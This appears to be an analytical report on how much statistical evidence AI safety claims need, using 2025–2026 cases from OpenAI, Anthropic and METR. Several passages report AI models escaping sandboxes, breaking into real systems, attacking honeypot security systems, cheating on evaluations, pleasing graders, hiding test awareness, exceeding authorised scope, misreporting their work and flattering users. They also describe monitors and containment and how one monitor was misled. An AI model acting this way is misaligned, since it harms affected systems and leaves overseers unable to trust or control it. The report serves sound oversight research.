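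Other evaluators' results also support claims of ability better than claims of low risk. Engadget, in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, describes a simulated company network built by the UK's AI Security Institute. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The institute stressed that its results show models' minimum capabilities, not their upper limits. Twelve successes in 12 attempts support the cautious claim that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds at least 78% of the time under those conditions, at 95% confidence. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are weaker evidence of low risk, because better prompting or tools might have helped it succeed.

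Technical choices can favour one claim over another. METR estimates how long a task takes people by averaging the times of those who succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. METR's method is therefore cautious when used to claim that a model is capable, but not when used to claim that it poses little risk. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so METR's data support claims about the pace of progress more firmly than claims about one model's exact horizon.

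### More confidence, less content

With the same data, a developer who demands more confidence has to make a weaker claim. If 520 prompts produce no harmful answers, the developer can say with 80% confidence that the harm rate is at most 0.31%. The limit rises to 0.57% at 95% confidence, 0.88% at 99%, and 1.32% at 99.9%. To claim the 0.57% limit with 99% confidence, the developer would need 800 prompts with no harmful answers, instead of 520.

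The same trade-off applies to a claim that a fix worked. In the earlier test of 3,679 prompts per model, the unfixed model gave 37 harmful answers and the fixed one gave 20, a fall of 0.46 percentage points. The developer can say with 90% confidence that the true fall was at least 0.20 points, and with 95% confidence at least 0.13 points. At 99% confidence, the developer can't claim that the rate fell at all.

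### Which claims a clean test supports

Kaur sets out how many prompts a developer needs to support claims of different strengths. The figures apply when the prompts are independent and none gets a harmful answer. A "shift in belief" is the factor by which the result lowers the odds that the model is unsafe, assuming that an acceptable model has half the harm rate of an unsafe one.

| Claim | Unsafe rate 1% | Unsafe rate 0.1% | Unsafe rate 0.01% |
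|---|---|---|---|
| The harm rate has a stated upper bound, at 95% confidence | any number | any number | any number |
| Belief shifts twofold towards safety | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| An unsafe model would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Belief shifts tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Belief shifts a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

A developer can always state an upper bound on the harm rate, but it may be too high to be useful. Ten clean answers show only that the rate is at most 26%. The value of a shift in belief depends on the starting point. If the model was equally likely to be safe or unsafe before the test, a twofold shift in the odds towards safe leaves a 33% chance that it is unsafe, a tenfold shift leaves 9%, and a hundredfold shift leaves 1%.

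Each column gives a harm rate the developer wants to rule out. A clean run of 1,386 prompts shifts belief about a 1% rate by a factor of more than a thousand, but about a 0.1% rate by only a factor of two. A developer who uses the 1% column because it requires fewer prompts has shown very little about rarer harms, which may be more serious.

With 520 prompts, a developer can make every claim in the 1% column except the hundredfold shift, but only the upper-bound claim in the other two columns. Kaur considers a tenfold shift a stronger claim than any developers currently make in their system cards. Stating exactly what a test supports therefore keeps a developer from claiming too much, and can also let it claim more than "we observed no harmful outputs".

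At an unsafe rate of 0.001%, even a twofold shift would take 138,629 clean answers, more than the 100,000 that Kaur treats as feasible. Kaur recommends that developers who suspect a harm is this rare say openly that clean results cannot certify the model, and identify the other evidence they rely on.

The figures also depend on the assumption that an acceptable model is half as harmful as an unsafe one. If the acceptable model had a tenth of the unsafe model's harm rate, a hundredfold shift at an unsafe rate of 1% would take 509 prompts instead of 915. A developer could therefore make a small test look more convincing by comparing the unsafe model with an unusually safe one.

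### When cautious assumptions pile up

Evaluators often make several cautious adjustments to the same result. Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, which puts the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful answers at 0.57%. The prompts share templates, so the evaluator applies the design effect of 1.9 from the earlier example, and the bound rises to about 1.09%. The grader catches only 80% of harmful answers, so the evaluator divides by 0.8 and gets roughly 1.4%.

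This calculation is approximate. It treats the grader's 80% as exact, although the evaluator would have to estimate it. Kaur also warns that dividing the number of prompts by the design effect is a rough shortcut, and advises evaluators to model the similarity between prompts directly. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the beta-binomial model that Kaur suggests gives a bound of 0.82% before the grader correction and about 1.0% after it. The shortcut therefore raises the final figure by about a third, without the evaluator having chosen to be that much more cautious.

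Using a cautious value for every uncertain input can have a similar effect. Suppose a risk figure is the product of three independent quantities that are equally uncertain on a logarithmic scale. If the evaluator sets each at its 95th percentile, the product is at the 99.8th percentile, which is much more extreme than the 95% bound a reader might take it for.

A reader who sees only "1.4%" cannot tell how much comes from the model's behaviour and how much the evaluator added for caution. A regulator might double the figure to be safe, without knowing that the evaluator has already more than doubled it. If the evaluator later finds a grader that catches every harmful answer, nobody can update the figure without knowing which corrections it contains.

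An undisclosed conservative adjustment can create a false improvement. Suppose two versions of a model each give no harmful answers to the same 520 prompts. If last year's report gave the adjusted upper bound of 1.4% on the rate of harmful answers and this year's gives the unadjusted 0.57%, the model appears to have become much safer, even though the results are identical.

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is easier to check because it describes each cautious step. METR wanted an upper limit on what OpenAI's models could do over the following six months. It assumed that OpenAI might have had a similarly capable model 60 days before the release, and took the 97.5th percentile of its projections. This gave a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR then adopted a limit of 20 hours, which was still below the level it considered dangerous. Readers can disagree with individual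 steps, but they cannot fully check the 20-hour limit because METR justified it partly with confidential information.

Disclosing every step does not settle which reading is right. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol shortly after that period ended, for example, and estimated its time horizon at below 20 hours when it counted cheating as failure, but above 20 hours when it left out the runs with cheating or counted them as successes.

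### What caution gains and what it costs

A strict standard makes a passed test more credible. Suppose a developer accepts a model only if it gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts. A model with a harm rate of 0.5% is then about 14 times as likely to pass as one with a harm rate of 1%.

Having to report an upper bound discourages weak testing, as the non-inferiority rule does. A run of 52 prompts with no failures gives a bound of 5.6%, compared with 0.06% for 5,200 prompts.

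The drawback of a conservative standard is that nearly every model fails, as it would if a regulator required 915 safe answers in a row. If a single harmful answer to 520 prompts means failure, a model with a 0.5% harm rate fails about 93% of the time and one with a 1% rate fails more than 99% of the time, so a failure barely helps to tell them apart. Exactly one harmful answer is about seven times as likely to come from the safer model as from the other, yet the rule rejects any model that gives one. A laboratory that classifies a model as dangerous whenever it cannot rule danger out will have a similar problem if it can never do so.

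Strict standards also reject real improvements. Suppose a fix lowers the harm rate from 1% to 0.3%, and the developer will accept it only if the 95% upper bound is below 0.5%. With 1,000 independent prompts and a perfect grader, the fix passes if the model gives at most one harmful answer, which happens about one time in five. If the evaluator also applies the rough corrections for similar prompts and for harm the grader misses, even a run with no harmful answers gives an upper bound of 0.71%, so the fix cannot pass.

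Under some cautious standards, good behaviour alone cannot provide reassurance. METR found the faults it saw in GPT-5.6 Sol partly reassuring, because they suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious misalignment. METR said it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to avoid detection. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned far less often than its predecessor that it was being tested. OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that this could mean the model was hiding its awareness.

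That suspicion is reasonable, but an evaluator who treats bad behaviour as a fault and good behaviour as possible concealment needs another way for a model to pass. METR says that checking whether models are learning to evade monitoring requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release test does not provide. An evaluator who demands more proof should therefore say what evidence would be enough.

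### Publishing the estimate beside the verdict

A report that gives only a pass or a fail can make it impossible to rank two fixes. Suppose fix A leaves 20 harmful answers in 5,000, and fix B leaves 1 in 520. Both fail a rule that requires an upper bound below 0.5% on the harm rate. Ranking them by their upper bounds would favour A, at about 0.58%, over B, at 0.91%, but B's bound is higher only because the developer tested it less. B's measured harm rate is 0.19%, less than half of A's 0.40%.

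The developer can avoid this by publishing the estimates and their 95% intervals beside the verdict. A's interval runs from about 0.24% to 0.62%, and B's from less than 0.01% to 1.07%. Neither fix has met the standard, and the data do not show which is better, but B looks promising enough to justify more testing. The developer can keep the release rule as strict as before and use the estimates to decide what to do next.

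METR did something similar in a study of how quickly Anthropic's models are improving. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that, on Anthropic's benchmark index, improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR itself judged that the pace had roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It said the estimate could be too high because the index measures tasks that are easy to check, or too low because of further automation of research.

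The evidence behind a published interval may remain private. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers advance faster. METR acknowledged that readers therefore had to trust its judgement more than was ideal.

A single number and its interval may also leave out important information about what the evaluator measured. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. He recommends reading time horizons alongside plots of how well human time predicts difficulty for models.

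For safety tests that find no harmful answers, Kaur proposes a reporting template that lists the exact upper bound beside one adjusted for similar prompts, along with the claim that the result supports. The template also includes the number of harmful answers, the number of trials and the reason for the chosen threshold. Developers could report most of this with little effort. Yet in a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave both exact counts for a harm rate, and none that reported how similar results were within groups of prompts.

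When a developer publishes an exact figure, readers can accept the measurement and still dispute the developer's description of it. In its system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI called the amount of misaligned behaviour low in absolute terms, but it also gave the rate, about 0.25% of real coding tasks taken from OpenAI employees. Transformer pointed out that this is one task in 400, and that OpenAI's examples included making up research results.

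The drawback is that a developer may advertise a favourable estimate and ignore its interval. For example, a developer could announce that fix B had cut harmful answers from 1% to 0.19%, an 81% reduction, based on a single harmful answer in the test. Setting the release rule before the test and always quoting the estimate with its interval and the verdict would make this harder.

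## What evidence do developers and regulators require in practice?

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), results from the company's automated tests had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and began withdrawing it four days later.

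A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. The update's training included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI uses the same kind of ratings in its A/B tests, so a model that learns to please raters can do well in both training and testing. OpenAI had also tested the update's changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that the combination may have caused the problem.

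OpenAI was trying to avoid a false positive, in which a few testers' impressions would have held back an update that users liked. Instead it made a false negative error and missed a real side effect. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so the fault could reach many people before OpenAI withdrew the update.

OpenAI then promised to block a release if testers' impressions or indirect measurements indicated a problem, even if the A/B test looked good. It also promised to treat problems with deception, hallucination, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release. It had previously used its deception and hallucination tests mostly to track progress.

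The new rule will catch more faults and raise more false alarms. The balance depends on how many testers must have doubts to stop a release, which OpenAI's announcement does not specify. Suppose ten testers work independently, and each has a 10% chance of doubting a harmless update. If one doubt is enough to stop a release, they will block 65% of harmless updates. If three are needed, they will block only 7%. They will still stop 83% of bad updates under the three-doubt rule if each tester has a 40% chance of noticing the fault.

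### The degraded answers that Anthropic's tests missed

In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs intermittently worsened the answers of Anthropic's Claude models. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that users began complaining in early August, but the company could not easily tell their complaints from the normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Anthropic does not describe this as a deliberate policy, but waiting for a clearer signal keeps a company from investigating normal variation and also leaves real faults in place for longer.

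One bug sent 0.8% of requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers at first, and 16% at its worst. Suppose the model normally answers 70% of test questions correctly, but only 50% on the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the average score falls by 0.16 percentage points, and a developer would need about a million questions per version to detect the fall with 80% power. At 16%, the score falls by 3.2 percentage points, and about 2,600 questions per version are enough.

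Adding more test questions would not have revealed the routing error unless they passed through the system that serves users. Anthropic said it would start running quality evaluations continuously on that system. The bug also affected users unevenly, which the average did not show. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have follow-up messages sent there too, and about 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

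Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters. A check for one symptom can be far more sensitive than a general benchmark, because a model that is working properly almost never shows that symptom. If one answer in 1,000 contained stray characters, a sample of about 3,000 answers would have a 95% chance of including at least one.

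The remaining bug surfaced because Anthropic had assumed too early that a fix had worked. In December 2024 its engineers added a workaround for an error in how Claude picks words. In August 2025 they removed it, believing that new code had solved the underlying problem, which exposed a deeper bug that the workaround had been hiding. Anthropic later withdrew the new code from Sonnet 4 as well, although it could not reproduce the bug there. Weak evidence was enough in that case because an unnecessary withdrawal would have done little harm.

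### Treating a model as dangerous when in doubt

OpenAI takes a more cautious approach to dangerous capabilities. Its Preparedness Framework, which is its policy on severe risks, sets "High" and "Critical" levels of capability and requires stronger safeguards at each. *OpenAI*, a short Bloomberg Government report from December 2025, described the company as planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk (Coulton, 2025). In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

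On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on protected targets when told only the goal. OpenAI had only a few days of test results and some expert assessments, but it paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

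Like the non-inferiority rule, a "cannot rule out" rule leads to more precaution when the test is weak. Under the opposite rule, OpenAI could have carried on as before until it proved that Astra was Critical.

OpenAI published its evidence 25 days later. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a protected browser and gained full control of a protected operating system.

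The designation still required judgement, because it is not obvious that a browser and an operating system count as "many" critical systems. One correct precaution is also weak evidence of how often the rule raises false alarms. OpenAI can measure that rate only by finishing the assessment each time, as it did for Astra, and counting the models that fall below the level it had assumed.

### Do claims about safeguards meet the same standard?

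Showing that a model can carry out attacks is different from showing that its safeguards will prevent them. If evaluators err on the side of caution when they are unsure what a model can do, they should do the same when they are unsure whether its safeguards work. OpenAI wrote that it believed Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and supported this with several comparisons between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol.

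One comparison used "honeypots", tempting opportunities to cheat. The tester gave each model very hard hacking tasks and watched whether it would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. The text of the announcement doesn't give the number of tests, though OpenAI promised more detail in Astra's system card.

Even a small test would provide convincing evidence that the models differ. With 25 tests each, GPT-5.6 Sol would have made 14 attempts and Astra none. If the two models were equally likely to make such attempts, all 14 would come from GPT-5.6 Sol only about once in 210,000 times. But a small test would leave much more uncertainty about how often Astra might still attack. If Astra made no attempts, the 95% upper bound on its rate would be 11% after 25 tests and 0.6% after 500.

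OpenAI also reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to overcome a model's refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Compliance fell by about four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten jailbreaks would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI relies on further layers of protection to stop such an attacker, including automated filters and stricter refusals for high-risk accounts. The refusal rate alone does not measure how well the combined layers work.

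Neither comparison isolates the effect of the safety training, because GPT-5.6 Sol is a different model rather than Astra without the training. This matters more to a developer deciding whether to use the same training again than it does for the decision to release Astra, which depends on how safe Astra is, whatever the cause.

OpenAI found Astra far more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its authorised scope, but Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. Both findings could be correct. The institute used different situations, and a more capable model may complete attacks that a weaker one would attempt but fail to complete. OpenAI designed its honeypots around a past incident, so they are better for checking whether that fault is gone than for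 finding new ones.

Tests against past incidents also supply very few cases. OpenAI said that its production safeguards would have prevented the incident behind the honeypots. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked three incidents involving its own models. If these were three independent draws from all such incidents, blocking all three would show, with 95% confidence, only that the filters stop at least 37% of them. Another Anthropic monitor missed the most worrying of the three because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the attack as a simulation.

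OpenAI would have to rule out an unacceptable rate of harm with the safeguards in place to meet the standard it applied to Astra's capabilities. The announcement shows improvements, often large ones, but does not specify what rate would be unacceptable or give an upper bound on the remaining rate.

### What the companies had before they resumed work

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 30 July Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents during similar tests, and it later found a fourth. Both companies paused some of their work, much of it reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.

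| Paused work | When it resumed | What the company reported doing first |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | After two weeks | Strengthened and attacked its own research systems, and widened monitoring |
| OpenAI: its largest planned training run | 28 August | Put new safety and security requirements in place |
| Anthropic: hacking tests | By 31 August | Added real-time monitoring, moved high-risk tests to stronger isolation, and set rules for outside testers |
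| Anthropic: higher-risk reinforcement learning | Mostly by 31 August, after several weeks | Added a monitor that looks for attempts to escape; some environments stayed paused |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | 1 October | Had AI agents try to escape, then repaired the flaws they found |

Most of these steps concern containment, meaning what a model can reach if it misbehaves, rather than whether its behaviour changed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said on 18 August that the largest run would wait for "more evidence of alignment". OpenAI restarted the run ten days later, citing the new requirements. It published test results for Astra shortly afterwards, but did not say which result, if any, was the condition for restarting.

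Containment is still a sensible first step. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet, as intended. A developer can also check a network connection more directly than a model's motives. But containment has to work every time if the model's behaviour has not improved.

### When an alarm goes off

Under OpenAI's new monitoring rule, if the monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

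Such a rule is hard to follow when breaches are rare. Suppose 100,000 runs include ten real breaches, and the monitor catches nine of them but also flags 0.1% of the harmless runs. That produces about 100 false alarms, so only about one alarm in twelve is real. Staff who see mostly false alarms may be too quick to dismiss a real one. OpenAI tries to prevent this by putting each alarm through more thorough automated checks before alerting staff.

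Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's automated monitors had flagged some training environments that rewarded cheating or did not work properly. Human reviewers dismissed some of these flags as false positives, and those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now making flags harder to dismiss.

Anthropic had acted faster in February, when a model in training began writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It took this as a sign that the model was learning to please its graders, so it discarded three days of training and changed the environments. The evidence was qualitative, like the doubts of OpenAI's testers in 2025, but repeating three days of training was far less serious than releasing a model with the habit.

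A written rule may not work in practice. On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training got around a restriction and reached a public chatbot, although it was not supposed to have internet access. According to Mint, the monitor alerted staff after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours. If the alarm was of the most serious kind, staff should have cleared it or paused the run about two hours earlier.

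### Searching for what is still wrong

After that incident, OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how the company built offline environments and used its strongest models to attack them. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying the agents found unknown software flaws, escaped their environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed work on 1 October.

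OpenAI said in its summary, which The Tribune also quotes, that the search had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors detecting them. There could still be routes that are difficult to exploit, or easy ones that the monitors would detect. Like a positive control, the successful escapes show that the search could find real weaknesses, but they also make it more likely that others remain.

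A developer can estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered by having two teams search separately. Suppose one team finds ten flaws, the other finds eight, and four flaws are on both lists. The second team found four of the first team's ten, so its eight flaws are probably about 40% of the total, which would be 20. The teams have found 14 between them, leaving about six. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking some animals and seeing how many they catch again. The estimate will be too low if some flaws are much harder to find than others.

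An outside check would make OpenAI's repairs to its internal systems more credible. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report, says that the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in these systems earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified this.

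Anthropic's search for past incidents shows that finding no new incidents doesn't prove there are none. Its original scan of about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests found three incidents but missed a fourth, because it overlooked some transcripts with internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This wider search found the four known incidents and no others as serious. But a search that finds four out of four known incidents can only be said, with 95% confidence, to catch at least 47% of such incidents. Even that figure may be too high, because Anthropic already knew about these four.

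### Had the models' behaviour improved?

Anthropic's tests before release had not shown that its models might misbehave so seriously. The tests had never included a hacking exercise with mixed signals about whether it was real and no solution within the permitted limits. Anthropic has since added one.

Anthropic also had to correct its first explanation of the incidents. In July it said they looked closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning described the real internet as a simulation. It then re-ran parts of the most worrying incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, varying the evidence the model saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims based on the model's stated beliefs.

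In a simulated version of that incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, which is a large improvement but still high for a severely harmful action. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic doubts how far the result applies to real systems.

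In a separate experiment to test one possible cause, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments where it could cheat for rewards. In simulations, this model tried to escape and attack other systems, while the same model before that training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. The experiment is good evidence that rewarding cheating can cause such behaviour, because it includes a proper baseline. It is weaker evidence for Anthropic's view that cleaning up its training environments earlier in the year is a major reason its released models behave better, since those models differ in many other ways.

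### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

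Mint reports that the model had improved in another respect, becoming less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. OpenAI had to choose between a more persistent model and one that reliably stayed within its limits. An average over all its tests could have hidden this trade-off, because a gain in persistence might have outweighed a loss of honesty. OpenAI avoided that error by requiring the model to pass on scope and honesty separately.

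The decision was also the opposite of OpenAI's 2025 decision about GPT-4o, when good results on some measures outweighed doubts about another. But outsiders can't tell how strict the new standard is, because the press reports give neither the failure rates nor the level OpenAI required.

According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI will look for the cause, keep the same base model for future versions and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. If OpenAI then repeats the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, a pass may show only that the model has learned to do well on those tests. Tests in situations the trainers have not seen would be better evidence.

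### What companies disclose

The reports of 2026 describe incidents and decisions in detail, but they often leave out the numbers readers need to check a claim about a fix. In the preliminary review of nine documents described earlier, Kaur found the same gap. Kaur's reporting template would also have developers state what counts as one trial, the smallest effect they planned to detect, and how often the test finds the fault in a model known to have it. For the honeypot test, the number of trials alone would let readers calculate an upper bound on Astra's attack rate.

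Kaur also recommends that developers publish their test plan and decision criteria before they decide on release. Readers could then see whether a developer chose its criteria before or after it saw the results. For the same reason, independent bodies would keep some test prompts private and judge whether each test was strong enough to support the claim based on it.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that companies should test each model before and after adding safeguards, and report both results. The first result shows how much harm is possible if someone gets past the safeguards, and the second shows how well the safeguards hold. Most of the companies they reviewed in 2025 published only one of the two.

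Testing a model only with its safeguards on does not show how much the safeguards contribute. Suppose a model with safeguards gives dangerous help in 2% of tests. If the rate without them is 60%, the safeguards stop nearly all of the dangerous help. If it is 3%, they stop only a third, and the model is mostly safe because it knows little. If a later version knew enough to reach 60% without safeguards, and the same safeguards still stopped only a third, it would give dangerous help in 40% of tests.

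Bowen and colleagues used two models that are now old, GPT-4o and o1, to show why it matters to measure both what a model knows and how often it complies with dangerous requests. Both models answered 70% to 75% of a set of chemistry questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests based on those questions, and o1 with fewer than 15%. The researchers had no access to the models without safeguards, so they used the chemistry questions as a substitute for a real "before" test. Their example does not show how much the safeguards contributed.

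Developers can compare a model with and without safeguards themselves, either by switching off an automated filter and testing the same model again or by keeping a copy from before its safety training. Publishing details of a model's dangerous capabilities could help attackers, so Bowen and colleagues accept that companies may, at a minimum, disclose only whether a model exceeds a threshold set in advance. They also want government institutes to have secure access to versions of the models without safeguards.

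Anthropic has arranged something similar for its incidents. For at least eight weeks, METR will have access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. This lets an outsider examine evidence that the company will not publish.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to evaluate them and reduce the risks. The Act does not set a sample size, significance level or minimum statistical power. Developers can follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose Safety and Security chapter covers these models, to help show that they comply with the Act, or they can show this in another way.

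In the United States, NIST's guidance on evaluating AI models is voluntary, and NIST is not a regulator. In 2026, NIST distinguished between a model's result on a fixed set of questions and its performance on all similar questions. A developer that treats the two as the same does not break a law just by doing so.

OpenAI has written a single governance framework to cover the EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier models. It applies the framework's risk assessments to released models, but to internal models only in some cases involving the risk that a model will get around human oversight. This limit matters because the incidents of summer 2026 happened during testing and training, before any release decision.

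Drug companies know more precisely than AI developers what they have to prove. When the FDA required the upper end of a confidence interval to be below 1.8, a company could calculate how large a trial it needed, and an outsider could check whether it had passed. Kaur finds that current evaluators of AI models, including METR and the UK institute, focus less on whether a test is large enough than on whether its results carry over to new situations. Kaur attributes this to the lack of standards for the whole field.

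Engadget reports that Florida's attorney general has asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. Such an order would give someone outside the company a say in whether the evidence is good enough, but the overseer would still have to decide how much evidence to require.
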